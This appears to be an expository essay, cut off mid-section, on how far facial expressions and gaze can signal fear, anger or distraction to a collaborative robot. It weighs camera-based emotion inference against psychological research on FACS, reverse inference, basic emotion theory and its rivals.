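# Facial expression and gaze as safety signals for a robot: what the psychology supports

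## What the robot measures and what it tries to infer

Robots that share a workspace with people mostly protect them by physical means, such as limits on speed and force or sensors that detect when someone comes too close. Some designs also use a camera to film the worker, patient or passer-by. Software computes where the person's eyes point and how their face moves, and the robot slows down, stops or changes path if the result suggests that the person is distracted or frightened. Distracted here means that the person's attention is directed away from what they need to notice to stay safe. These designs assume that gaze shows what people attend to and that the face shows what they feel, but psychologists have disputed both claims for decades.

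In an Italian experiment on gaze, reported in *Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots* (Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026), 26 people wore eye-tracking glasses while assembling wooden boxes beside a UR5e, a small industrial arm. The controller calculated the distance, within the wearer's field of view, between the gripper and the point the wearer was looking at. The arm could run at twice its normal speed when the wearer looked at the gripper. It slowed as the gripper moved away from the gaze point, and was back at normal speed by the time the gripper had left the field of view. The glasses also recorded pupil width, which in one version of the experiment served as a measure of mental workload and helped set how far the arm could speed up. Distance was the only measure of attention. The team assumed that this distance reflects attention and that an attentive worker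 will avoid a collision. None of the outcomes they recorded, which ranged from assembly time and errors to questionnaire scores, tests either assumption.

A hypothetical arm could use a camera on the bench instead of the glasses, and slow down when the worker looks startled as well as when the worker looks away. It would need a longer chain of steps, and the steps would differ in kind.

### From camera image to robot speed

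*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that covers most of the chain and lists human-robot interaction among its uses. A detector first finds the face in the image. A second network then locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It was trained on two image collections, one with 68 landmarks marked per face and the other with 98. For each landmark, the network estimates how probable every position is, and the software averages the positions, weighted by probability, to get a pair of coordinates. Three separate modules then use these coordinates and a more general numerical description of the face. One estimates which action units (AUs) are present. An AU is a single numbered facial movement, such as lowering the brows. Another module gives the horizontal and vertical angle of each eye, and the third picks one of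 eight emotion labels.

Everything up to the action units and the gaze angles is measurement. The software makes more errors when the head is turned away or the light is poor, but another person could settle these by looking, for example, at whether the brow came down. The emotion label is an inference about what the person feels, which a camera can't record.

The emotion module in OpenFace 3.0 was trained on AffectNet, a collection of about a million face images sorted into eight emotion categories. It predicts a label directly from the software's description of the face, without using the action units, which measure facial movements. A developer who sees the label "fear" therefore cannot tell which movement produced it.

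The toolkit has no "distracted" output, so a developer has to add a rule, for instance that gaze more than a set number of degrees from the gripper for more than a second counts as distraction. The robot already has the gripper's position, which this rule needs, but someone has to decide what the worker should be watching. A worker who studies the screw in front of her while the arm swings behind her is concentrating on her job while paying little attention to the arm.

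In the last step, from label to speed, an engineer decides what the robot should do given the label, based on which mistakes are tolerable. This step reveals nothing more about the person. A use is restricting if the inferred state can only make the robot slower, more distant or more cautious, and relaxing if it can also make the robot faster or bring it closer. The Italian arm is a relaxing use because it moved faster than normal when the person looked at its gripper, and faster than recommended by ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work alongside people.

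Some newer systems skip the intermediate steps. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) gave short video clips to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that takes images and text, and asked it to describe in one or two sentences what emotions the human was expressing. The model produces no landmarks or action units, so its whole output is inference and an engineer has no measurements to inspect separately. The output took 6.82 seconds to arrive, which Hong and colleagues call unsuitable for reflexive reactions. They used the descriptions to adapt a robot's spoken apology.

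### The Facial Action Coding System

The action units come from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual for describing visible facial movements that the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. They drew heavily on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö, who had catalogued the facial configurations that the nineteenth-century French neurologist Duchenne described. The first edition is out of print, and according to the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System* page, coders should now score only from the 2002 revision.

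Each action unit corresponds to the contraction of one muscle or a group of muscles that move the face together. Coders see the skin shift and fold, not the muscle itself. Erika Rosenberg's *FACS Background* explains that they learn how each action changes the look of a face, practise making the movement themselves and learn to score its intensity. Four action units matter a good deal for a robot arm that responds to startled or angry faces. The right-hand column lists the emotions whose expression includes each movement, as proposed by Ekman and two colleagues in 1983.

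| Action unit | Visible movement | Muscle | Proposed as part of the expression of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU 1 | Inner brows rise | Frontalis, inner part | Fear, sadness, surprise |
| AU 4 | Brows lower | Corrugator supercilii, depressor supercilii | Anger, fear, sadness |
| AU 5 | Upper eyelids rise | Levator palpebrae superioris | Anger, fear, sadness, surprise |
| AU 12 | Lip corners pull back and up | Zygomaticus major | Contempt, happiness |

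That column is not part of FACS. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the research on faces and emotion, calls the system "purely descriptive". A coder who writes down AU 4 records only that the brows came down, not that the person is angry. Separate lists, of which EMFACS is the best known, pair combinations of action units with emotion words.

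The lists that match action units (AUs) to emotions do not agree. In the 1983 proposals, surprise consists of raised brows, wide eyes and a dropped jaw (AUs 1, 2, 5 and 26), and fear adds lowered brows, tightened lids and stretched lips. A 2017 list, which Barrett and colleagues present alongside the 1983 proposals, drops the lowered brows and stretched lips from fear. That leaves little more than tightened lids and a sudden backward jerk of the whole body to distinguish fear from surprise. The designers of an arm that should treat the two differently would have to pick a list, and FACS gives them no basis for choosing.

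People can describe facial movements fairly well. Expert coders train for many weeks, and Barrett and colleagues put their agreement on individual action units at about .80, where 1 is perfect. Software now codes some action units automatically, but less accurately outside the laboratory.

### Where the eyes point

Gaze estimation means computing from images where a person's eyes are pointed, with an error measured in degrees. The direction depends on the rotation of the head and the rotation of the eyes within it. Facial landmarks help estimate the head's rotation, because the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth in the image changes as the head turns. The appearance of the eye region indicates the eyes' rotation, because the iris sits nearer one corner when the eye turns sideways and the upper lid drops when the eye looks down. Older programs fitted a geometric model of the eyeball to these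 cues. Most recent ones train a network on images paired with known directions. OpenFace 3.0 has four small output layers for gaze, one for each angle of each eye, and its training penalised the squared difference between the predicted and true angles. A researcher can establish the true angle by asking someone to look at a mark on the wall and working out the angle with a tape measure.

The robot can use the gaze angle and the positions of the worker's head and its own gripper to compute whether the worker's line of sight meets the gripper. It cannot compute whether the worker notices the gripper, because people can shift their attention without moving their eyes. Psychologists call this covert attention, and they call attention that moves with the eyes overt attention.

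### Reverse inference

Both halves of the imaginary arm thus end in the same kind of reasoning, from an observed sign back to a hidden state. Barrett and colleagues call this reverse inference. What it needs is a conditional probability, P(state | sign): the probability that the worker is afraid, given a startled face. Laboratory studies of expression usually supply the opposite quantity, P(sign | state), because the researcher first tries to frighten people and then counts startled faces. Bayes' rule connects the two:

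P(state | sign) = P(sign | state) × P(state) / P(sign)

The denominator of P(state | sign) counts every appearance of the sign, including those without the state, so it can be very large. As an invented example, suppose a worker is afraid in 100 of every 100,000 moments beside the arm. Suppose also that a startled face appears in 80 per cent of those moments and in 5 per cent of the others, when a colleague shouts a greeting or a screw rolls off the bench. The camera then films 80 startled faces that go with fear and 4,995 that do not, so P(sign | state) is 0.8 but P(state | sign) is below 0.02. If the face accompanied fear every time, P(state | sign) would rise only to about 0.02. If the face still appeared in 80 per cent of fearful moments but in only 0.1 per cent of the others, P(state | sign) would rise to about 0.44. When a state is rare, P(state | sign) therefore depends far more on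 how seldom the face appears without the state than on how often it appears with it.

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for a justified reverse inference from the face. One is reliability, which is how often the sign appears when the state is present. Frightened workers, for example, should look startled more often than chance would predict. Following earlier work, the review counts a rate of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. The rate alone can mislead, because somebody who scowls through an entire shift will also scowl when angry, which will seem to confirm a link between scowling and anger.

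Specificity is how rarely a sign appears when the state it is meant to indicate is absent. If people also scowl when they are confused, have indigestion or are trying to get their way, a scowl is a poor sign of anger, even if angry people always scowl.

Generalizability is whether the pattern holds for other people and in other places. Barrett and colleagues are concerned with generalizing from the laboratory to ordinary life, and from students in rich countries to people in small, remote societies. For a robot builder, the concern is that the expressions students make while watching film clips may be a poor guide to those of workers on a warehouse night shift.

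Validity is the hardest condition to meet, and according to the review, studies almost never address it. Even if observers everywhere called a certain face "afraid" and never used the word for any other face, the people with that face might not be afraid. To find out, a researcher needs evidence about the person's state that doesn't come from the face and preferably doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

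If reliability is poor, the arm keeps moving at normal speed beside a frightened person, whereas poor specificity makes it keep slowing for someone who is only concentrating. When the robot uses expressions only to restrict its motion, this unnecessary slowing wastes time and tries people's patience but doesn't directly injure anyone.

### The missing standard

Barrett and colleagues argue that there is no objective standard for checking which emotion a person is feeling. Instruments can record heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and brain activity without anyone's judgement, but the pooled results of hundreds of experiments show no set of bodily changes that identifies a single emotion. In anger, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Patterns of brain activity that separate anger from fear in one study have failed to reappear in the next.

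The method is also circular, because anyone looking for the bodily signature of fear must first decide which moments were fearful, and that decision depends on someone's judgement. It may be the judgement of a researcher, who assumes that spiders or electric shocks frighten people, or of an onlooker. Most often it is the participant's own report, but people can fail to notice their own state, and some have a condition called alexithymia and cannot put their feelings into words. The "accuracy" of a face reader is therefore agreement with one of these judgements, and Barrett and colleagues advise substituting the word "agreement" wherever "accuracy" appears.

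Emotion can still be inferred from what people do and say. A worker who jumps back from the robot's arm and says a minute later that it scared her was very probably frightened. But a face-reading system's score depends on whose judgement its output is compared with, and that choice can change the score considerably.

Hong and colleagues come close to showing this within one paper. In their first study, 60 online annotators described the emotions of people in 36 clips, each showing a robot and a person handing over objects during a craft task. Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions had a mean similarity of 0.860 to the annotators'. In the second study, 40 people packed sweets with a delivery robot that sometimes stopped too far away by design, and they wrote down their own feelings after each delivery. The similarity between Gemini's descriptions and these self-reports was 0.693.

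The scores compare numerical encodings of two texts, so 0.860 does not mean that the model was right 86 per cent of the time. Even crude descriptions can score high. In the first study, an older combination of face classifier and object detector scored 0.771 with outputs such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". The tasks also differed, and participants reported their feelings only after the event. Hong and colleagues mention both differences but still think it more likely that the model, like any onlooker, describes how people appear and misses part of how they feel. Their explanation seems right. A stronger model would probably match the onlookers more closely, but it would still have only the same picture from which to infer feelings.

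The paper's title refers to the well-known complaint that face-reading systems mistake a frown of concentration for anger. The paper's evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. On a scale of how positive a text is, the older classifier's output scored 0.432 below the human observers', and Hong and colleagues conclude that the classifier often assigned a negative mood to people who were merely busy. However, both of its sample outputs in the paper contain the word "neutral". Labelling someone "neutral" when an observer wrote "content" would also lower the classifier's score, even if it never mistook concentration for anger. Gemini 2.5 Flash's output scored 0.583 above the observers'.

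### What makers claim

Companies nevertheless sell emotion recognition with a single accuracy figure. UBTECH (2026), a Chinese robot maker, launched a life-size companion humanoid called the UWORLD U1 at the end of June 2026 and stated that its language model recognises more than 20 "fine-grained emotional states" with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Its press release gives no dataset, test or standard of comparison. KrASIA's *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* attributes the same figure to Michael Tam, the company's chief brand officer. The figure may not be for faces alone, since the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报 (*Economic Information Daily*), in *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), repeats it in an article that describes the industry's emotion models as combining voice, face and body movement. The same article reports that the region of Guangxi bought 35 KZ100 companion robots for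 welfare homes and community care centres for the elderly. It credits the robots with recognising and soothing anxiety, but gives no figures to support this.

The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret unless UBTECH publishes what the model's answers were compared with. This could be the emotion that actors were told to portray, the judgement of onlookers, or what users themselves reported at the time. Users' own reports are the hardest to obtain and the most relevant to a companion robot in the home. The company would also need to report how often each state occurred in the test. If nine clips in ten showed a calm person, a program that always answered "calm" would score 90 per cent without recognising anything. Separate figures for misses and false alarms in each state would reveal this, provided the model had not been trained on the people in the test. Trained coders reach about .80 when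 they judge whether a single visible movement took place. The two numbers measure different things, but UBTECH should publish its test if it reports a higher number for 20 states that cannot be seen.

### The rival views

How much a builder should expect from such a test depends on what faces and eyes reveal, which researchers dispute. Basic emotion theory holds that certain emotions evolved with characteristic expressions that people share across cultures. The behavioural ecology view treats facial movements as social signals of what a person is about to do or wants from others, rather than readouts of feeling. The constructionist view holds that emotions vary with the situation and have no fixed facial sign. Appraisal theory links single facial movements to a person's evaluations of an event, such as whether it is new or blocks a goal. Some researchers treat gaze direction as a good stand-in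 for attention, while others point out that people can look straight at something and fail to notice it.

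## The view that faces express emotions

Basic emotion theory gives a robot's designer more reason than rival views do to expect that a frightened worker will look frightened. *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions* (Keltner and Cordaro, 2015) describes emotions as "brief, unbidden, pancultural functional states" that help people deal with problems that mattered in evolution, such as a threatening rival or a crying child. On this account, an emotion prepares the whole person to act by changing their physiology, thinking and movements. It also changes their face and voice, and other people respond to what they see and hear.

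If so, people who feel the same emotion should tend to make similar facial expressions wherever they live, and other social mammals should behave much as we do in comparable situations. Keltner and Cordaro point out that human embarrassment resembles other species' appeasement displays, and that both calm conflict. They also cite work in which brief displays of love, such as a tilted head and open hands, were associated with the release of the hormone oxytocin, while signs of sexual desire, such as licking the lips, were not.

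The founding evidence for this view came from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a recent review, describes how Ekman asked members of a preliterate group there to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans. Researchers who later worked in other small-scale societies dispute how far this result extends. The claim was also narrower than some critics suppose. In a HuffPost article, Keltner and a co-author object that Darwin, whom they count as the founder of this tradition, thought that "only a specific set of expressions" was universal.

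### From event to face

In Ekman's neurocultural model, proposed in 1972, an event such as a robot arm swinging towards a worker's head triggers an affect programme, an inherited set of instructions for one emotion. The programme for fear changes the state of the body and sends a characteristic pattern of commands to the facial muscles. Display rules, which are learned norms about which feelings a person may show, to whom and how strongly, may then alter the expression. A worker who has learned not to look scared in front of colleagues may weaken the expression or mask it with a smile. Keltner and Cordaro add that display rules can also amplify an expression, depending on how much a culture values the emotion.

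Alan Fridlund, the psychologist most associated with the behavioural ecology view, gives a less flattering summary of Ekman's theory in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), an exchange between holders of three rival theories. Fridlund says that the programmes in Ekman's early theory triggered patterns left over from once-useful reflexes, and that culture had to restrain these patterns. In the 1990s, by his account, Ekman began to treat emotions instead as organised strategies for the recurring tasks of life.

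Because of display rules, the theory itself predicts that a robot relying on faces will sometimes miss fear. A worker who looks calm beside the arm may be calm or may be hiding fear, so the theory doesn't predict that faces will be highly reliable signals when other people are present. Display rules also make the theory hard to refute, because a defender can
say that a rule suppressed the expression whenever a frightened person doesn't look frightened. For a fair test, researchers therefore have to specify beforehand which rule applies and how it should change the face, or film people when they have no reason to hide anything.

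### Fear, surprise and anger

The arm's designer would most want to detect fear, surprise and anger. The table lists the movements that the theory predicts for each. The rows for fear and surprise follow the 1983 proposals by Ekman and two colleagues. The row for anger follows Ekman's description of what all forms of anger have in common, which the philosopher Andrea Scarantino quoted while moderating the 2015 debate.

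| Emotion | Predicted movements | Action units |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Inner and outer brows rise, upper lids rise, jaw drops | 1, 2, 5, 26 |
| Fear | The same, while the brows also lower and draw together, the lids tighten and the lips stretch sideways | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 20, 26 |
| Anger | Brows lower and draw together, upper lids rise, lips tighten | 4, 5, 23 |

Three facial movements distinguish fear from surprise, and they can be slight. Software that misses them will classify a terrified worker as surprised. This error makes no difference if the robot arm slows for both expressions.

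Anger is harder, because the theory also links the movement a camera is most likely to pick up, the lowering of the brows (AU 4), to several other states. When Cordaro asked people in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to act out 22 situations without words, they generally expressed confusion with furrowed brows, narrowed eyes and a tilted head. Yasmin Anwar's UC Berkeley announcement of a later study mentions people who furrow their brows in concentration while practising martial arts. The theory therefore doesn't justify reading a scowl as anger unless the lips are also tightened and the lids raised.

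### A looser theory than the critics describe

Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose review with colleagues set the four conditions for reverse inference, told Scientific American that researchers had long assumed facial expressions were "obligatory movements". If they were, each emotion would always produce its own expression, and that expression would never appear without the emotion. Few defenders of basic emotion theory now hold this view.

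The current version differs from it in three ways, the first being the number of emotions. *Emotional Expression* (2019), a review by Keltner, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Alan Cowen, counts more than 20 emotions that people signal, and describes the signals as patterns that unfold over time in several channels. Keltner and Cordaro count 24 states, but they include signals in the voice, touch and music. A camera trained on the face would miss many of these. For instance, people can convey gratitude by touching someone's arm but not by any distinct facial expression, and a smile conveys pride only if the person also tilts their head back and expands their posture.

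Research has also moved away from sharp boundaries between emotions. In *Semantic Space Theory*, Cowen and Keltner (2021) propose to learn from data how many distinct patterns of response there are, which concepts describe them best, and whether they form separate clusters or blend into one another. They represent each reaction as a point in a space with many axes, one for each kind of emotion. A worker's reaction might be high on surprise, fairly high on amusement and low on everything else. A classifier that picks one of eight labels, such as the one in OpenFace 3.0, would lose most of this information.

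The last change matters most for inference. Keltner and Cordaro replace the older theory's one-to-one match between behaviour and emotion with "probabilistic associations". In the 2015 debate they concede that correlations between the predicted facial movements and people's reports of the emotion tend to lie between .25 and .40. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about 6 to 16 per cent of their variation. They also concede that the full textbook patterns occur less often than early researchers assumed. The newest statement of the theory, in *The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026), treats each emotion as a family of related states that has no defining essence and whose members vary with the individual and the culture.

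Keltner and Cordaro attribute part of the weakness in the link between emotion and facial expression to how the studies are run. Participants often report their feelings some time after the event, and laboratories seldom present anything like a real threat or insult. This defence is reasonable, since someone watching a film of a snake is in no danger. If it is right, the link should be stronger when the danger is real, and a robot arm moving towards someone's head would test that better than most films.

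Sauter has gone further. In *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026), she and her three co-editors of a journal issue on the subject write that expressions do not provide "a direct readout of an internal state", because people regulate them to varying degrees. The editors also note that most research has been on how well observers recognise expressions. A robot needs evidence about when people produce expressions, which the editors say has been studied much less.

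The two camps agree more than their public exchanges suggest about whether a given facial expression reveals one particular feeling. They still disagree about where the patterns of expression come from and how much of their meaning holds across cultures. Two very large studies by Cowen, Keltner and engineers at Google provide evidence on these questions.

### Six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), Cowen, Keltner and four Google researchers analysed six million public videos from 144 countries to find out whether people across the world make the same faces in the same kinds of situation.

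The team first needed software that could label facial expressions. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and picked the expressions they saw from a list of emotion words. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains that the raters got no training or definitions because the team wanted the impressions of ordinary people. A neural network then learned to predict these labels from the moving face, and the team kept the 16 of 28 categories on which it performed best.

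A second network labelled the situation in each of three million videos, using the picture, title and description. It distinguished 653 contexts, including weddings, fireworks and weightlifting. The team then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each of 12 world regions. Amusement, for example, went with practical jokes, and awe with fireworks. The team compared these associations between regions and found them 70 per cent preserved.

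The network that identified weddings processed footage that included the guests' faces, so it might have recognised a wedding partly by the smiles. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, using only the text to identify contexts. The regional pattern remained but was slightly weaker.

The 70 per cent figure describes how alike the whole tables of associations are from region to region, although Keltner and Monroy give it as the strength of the link between awe and fireworks. It does not measure how often people make a given face. If 3 per cent of wedding clips and 1 per cent of other clips contained a look of elation in every region, the association would be the same worldwide, but 97 per cent of wedding clips would lack the expression.

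The study also measured situations rather than feelings, since nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. Cowen acknowledges this in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, saying "We don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements" and adding that the same face at a sporting event might go with a better or worse feeling in one culture than in another. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made the same point. The study supports the claim that facial behaviour is orderly and that much of the order is shared. Basic emotion theory depends on that claim, but so does any theory in which people use their faces to deal with recurring social situations.

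Barrett objected to the labels because all the raters were from India and had to choose among emotion words such as "anger" instead of describing what they saw, such as a scowl. This objection has some force, but it doesn't overturn the result. The network applied one visual standard to every region, so if the look it labeled "triumph" appeared at sports events from Brazil to Japan, the regularity is real even if the word is wrong. However, an expression with no matching word on the raters' list could not appear in the results, so the method was better at finding similarities between regions than differences.

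For the robot arm the most awkward detail is the list of 16. It includes anger, surprise, pain and concentration, but fear is missing.

### Reactions with self-reports

The second study collected the self-reports that the first lacked. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, showed people 2,185 short videos, including births, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes. Participants filmed themselves with a webcam while watching at home, then chose emotion words from a list of 34 and rated the intensity of each. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, mostly in North America and Europe, and the Japanese survey had 61, who each watched far more videos. Together, the participants recorded 45,231 reactions.

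Human raters who could not see what the participant was watching judged which emotions each face showed, and a neural network produced similar ratings. This gave 102 numbers for each recording. The researchers then fitted a linear model that used viewers' faces to predict the feelings a video evoked, and tested it each time on a video they had not used to fit it.

To count how many kinds of feeling could be told apart from faces, the researchers compared a table of predicted feelings, X, with a table of reported feelings, Y. Each table had one row per video and one column per kind of feeling. They looked for the set of weights α on those columns that made the covariance Cov(Xα, Yα) as large as possible, then for a second set at right angles to the first, and so on. A set counted only if it also worked for participants left out of the calculation. Twelve sets passed, while comparing the English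 and Japanese self-reports gave 21, so people reported more kinds of feeling than could be told apart from their faces.

Some of the lost distinctions matter for safety. Fear merged with anxiety, which a cautious robot could tolerate, but anger merged with sadness. Observers distinguish more meanings in faces than this. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate photographed expressions and say what they conveyed, and found 28 dimensions of perceived meaning. The gap between 12 and 28 is only suggestive, because the two counts come from different materials and methods, but it fits the warning from Sauter and the other editors that recognition and production are separate matters.

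The study also provided some of the best evidence for display rules. A model trained on American faces barely predicted Japanese people's feelings from their faces, with a correlation of 0.01. When the researchers rescaled the facial measurements within each country, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the correlation rose to 0.67. Most of the difference therefore lay in how strongly people moved their faces. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60 per cent more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. Cowen and colleagues take this as evidence that the movements have largely the same meaning in both places. A robot whose detection threshold was tuned on American faces could still miss nearly all expressions in Japan until someone retunes it with local data.

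The instructions given to participants weaken the evidence considerably. Participants in early trials said they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers added the instruction "Use your face expressively" and asked people to react in a way that would let others understand their feelings. Those who complied were communicating on request, and they may have made the faces they thought they ought to make. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot call the reactions truly spontaneous. The study also had commercial ties, as five authors worked for Hume AI, which sells AI products, and six for Google, which paid for part of the research.

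### One face and the average of many

The study's most useful result for a robot is that a single recording of a face predicted feelings much less well than an average of many faces. When Cowen and colleagues averaged the faces of many people who had watched the same video, the faces predicted the average reported feeling with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single recording, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. A meta-analysis by Witkower and colleagues, which the paper cites, also found a modest link for individuals in small laboratory studies.

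People differ a great deal in how they react to the same thing. One American recording captured only 14.5 per cent of the relevant variation in the average American expression, so the correlation could be at most √0.145, or 0.38, even if the average face revealed the average feeling perfectly. The average face and the average feeling actually correlated at 0.70, and multiplying 0.38 by 0.70 gives 0.27, close to the observed 0.26. For Japan, where one recording captured 3.1 per cent, the maximum was 0.18.

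Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If one recording captures a share s of the variation, then by the formula in the paper the average of N people captures

Ns / (1 − s + Ns)

That comes to about 77 per cent with 20 Americans and about 39 per cent with 20 Japanese participants. The robot arm has one worker in front of it, so N is 1. Filming that worker for longer would average out chance variation from moment to moment, but not the worker's habitual way of showing or hiding emotions.

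These single-face figures measure how well one person's face predicts what viewers felt on average. A robot needs to know what a particular worker feels, which may differ from the average because the event really affected them differently. Cowen and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the variation in individual reports that faces could explain was specific to the individual, which is encouraging for their view. But faces may explain only a small part of the total variation, and the researchers say they cannot determine how accurately a face predicts one person's experience, because they do not know how consistently people report their own. The instruction to be expressive probably also made the faces more informative than those of people absorbed in assembling boxes.

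Even according to the theory, a startled face should only make fear more likely, not certain. The worker in the earlier example is afraid in 100 of every 100,000 moments. For a startled face to indicate an even chance of fear, it would have to be 999 times as common in fearful moments as in other moments. Keltner and Cordaro now defend looser associations between faces and emotions, which give no reason to expect a ratio that high. They would advise the designer to add the voice, posture and head movements, and they expect these signals combined with the face to be more reliable than the face alone. In 2015 they also noted that hardly anyone had studied these signals together.

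If basic emotion theory is right, facial reactions averaged over many people could show which of two paths for a robot's arm people find more frightening. A manufacturer could film several dozen volunteers as the arm approached them along each path, compare the average reactions, and choose the less frightening path before the robot met a worker.

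## The view that facial movements have no fixed emotional meaning

The constructionist view, which Lisa Feldman Barrett has done much to develop, mainly seeks to explain why facial movements vary so much within a single emotion. Averaging the faces of several dozen volunteers treats this variation as noise. On this view, an angry person's face moves in a way that suits the situation, including where they are, who they are with and whether they are tired or hungry. They might scowl, widen their eyes or even laugh.

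Two other accounts also reject a fixed link between a whole facial expression and an emotion. Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli, who defend the behavioural ecology view of faces as social signals, deny that people express emotions with their faces at all, whereas constructionists think they do. Appraisal theorists, such as the influential psychologist Klaus Scherer, attach fairly steady meanings to single facial movements, not to whole expressions.

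### Actors in 604 scenes

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that people make the expected faces in six common emotions more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough to identify the emotion from the face. Many of the experiments behind such reviews could hardly have shown how faces vary with the situation, because researchers typically give untrained people a single sentence of context, such as that someone has insulted them and they are very angry, and ask them to make the matching face.

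*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used richer material. The photographer Howard Schatz had given 155 professional actors detailed scenes to play and photographed them. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The team, which included Barrett, took 604 of the photographs, and three trained coders recorded the action units in each. A separate group of 839 people in the United States read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each scene evoked 13 emotions.

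To compare two faces, the team used a match score:

m = 2 × (action units the faces share) / (action units in the first + action units in the second)

The score, m, runs from 0 for faces with no movement in common to 1 for identical faces. The team first sorted the scenes by their strongest emotion and compared each actor's face with the expression basic emotion theorists have proposed for it. The median score was below 0.4 for nine of the 13 emotions, including anger. It was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, although only two photographs showed awe. Le Mau and colleagues graded these scores with the review's reliability bands, in which "moderate" starts at 40 per cent. Those bands describe how often a face appears, while m measures how far two faces overlap, so 0.44 for fear does not mean that 44 per cent of the actors made the fear face.

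The second analysis did not use the emotion words. A clustering program grouped scenes whose 13 ratings were similar. It tried every number of groups from one to 604, and the team kept the one at which the faces within groups matched best. This gave 80 groups, 34 of which had a median score of at least 0.4. The faces in only one of those 34 resembled a single proposed expression, the one for fear, and those in another resembled a blend of fear and surprise. Actors who played very similar scenes therefore often moved their faces alike, but their movements seldom matched the proposed expressions.

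Constructionists would expect this result, but the grouping is fragile. Ten of the 12 most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, and the team used the faces themselves to choose the number of groups, so some of the consistency may be due to chance.

The actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the angry scenes, and about half of all their scowls came from angry scenes. Only 128 of the 604 scenes, or 21 per cent, were angry, so a scowl more than doubled the chance of anger. Le Mau and colleagues present the result as a failure, since anyone who took a scowl for anger would be wrong half the time. A scowl would be weaker evidence of anger beside a robot arm if anger is rarer there. If a worker is angry in one moment out of 100, a scowl as informative as the actors' raises the chance of anger only to just under 4 per cent.

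Le Mau and colleagues also tested how viewers interpret faces. One group of 842 people judged the photographs alone, and another 845 judged each photograph together with its scene. Judgements of the face and scene together had a median correlation of 0.84 with judgements of the scene alone, but only 0.66 with judgements of the face alone. When the team separated the two influences statistically, the scene had more influence than the face on judgements of every emotion except anger. The comparison somewhat favoured the scenes, because they were detailed and some contained words such as "angry". Even so, a robot has a record of part of the scene, including how fast its arm just moved and how near it came to the worker's head, and this may be better evidence of fear than her face.

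The study did not measure what the actors felt, and their job is to convince an audience. It shows that skilled people convey anger in many ways, which is weaker than showing that angry people express it in many ways.

### Faces as moves in a social exchange

Fridlund developed the behavioural ecology view in the 1990s from biologists' work on animal signals. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, Fridlund recounts that biologists had come to see animals' displays as cues that other animals use to predict what the displayer will do next. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018), Crivelli and Fridlund apply this idea to people, writing that facial displays are "not about us, or what is inside us ...". The table gives some of their examples.

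| Face | Emotion, according to basic emotion theory | Possible use, according to the behavioural ecology view |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Happiness | Get the other person to play or be friendly |
| Scowl | Anger | Get the other person to submit |
| Gasp | Fear | Deflect an attack by submitting or preparing to retreat |
| Neutral | None, or a suppressed emotion | Lead the other person nowhere |

Crivelli and Fridlund warn against treating the right-hand column as a new set of fixed meanings, because how people use a face depends on who is present, their history and the setting. Trobriand Islanders, for instance, treat the gasping face as a threat. People also bluff, and others learn to be sceptical. If this is right, a worker who discovers that a startled face slows the robot's arm may start making one whenever she wants more time.

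The main evidence concerns smiles, which are common and easy to provoke. Kraut and Johnston reported in 1979 that bowlers smiled in 42 per cent of observations when interacting with others and in 4 per cent when not. In a later study, Olympic gold medallists smiled up to 76 per cent of the time while receiving medals or greeting spectators, but only 3 per cent during the anthem. Those the researchers questioned afterwards said they had been similarly happy throughout.

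In *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols filmed judo fighters at the moment of victory to study the Duchenne smile. In this smile, the muscle around the eye contracts together with the muscle that raises the lip corners. Basic emotion theorists have long regarded it as the mark of real happiness, although people can also fake it.

At a Spanish under-23 championship, two trained coders examined the first seven seconds after each win frame by frame. Of 55 winners, 13 smiled and eight showed a Duchenne smile. All eight did so while interacting with the audience, which the team defined narrowly as facing the spectators and making communicative gestures, such as a greeting or a sign of triumph. The most common movements were an open mouth, which may simply reflect exhaustion, and a lowered head.

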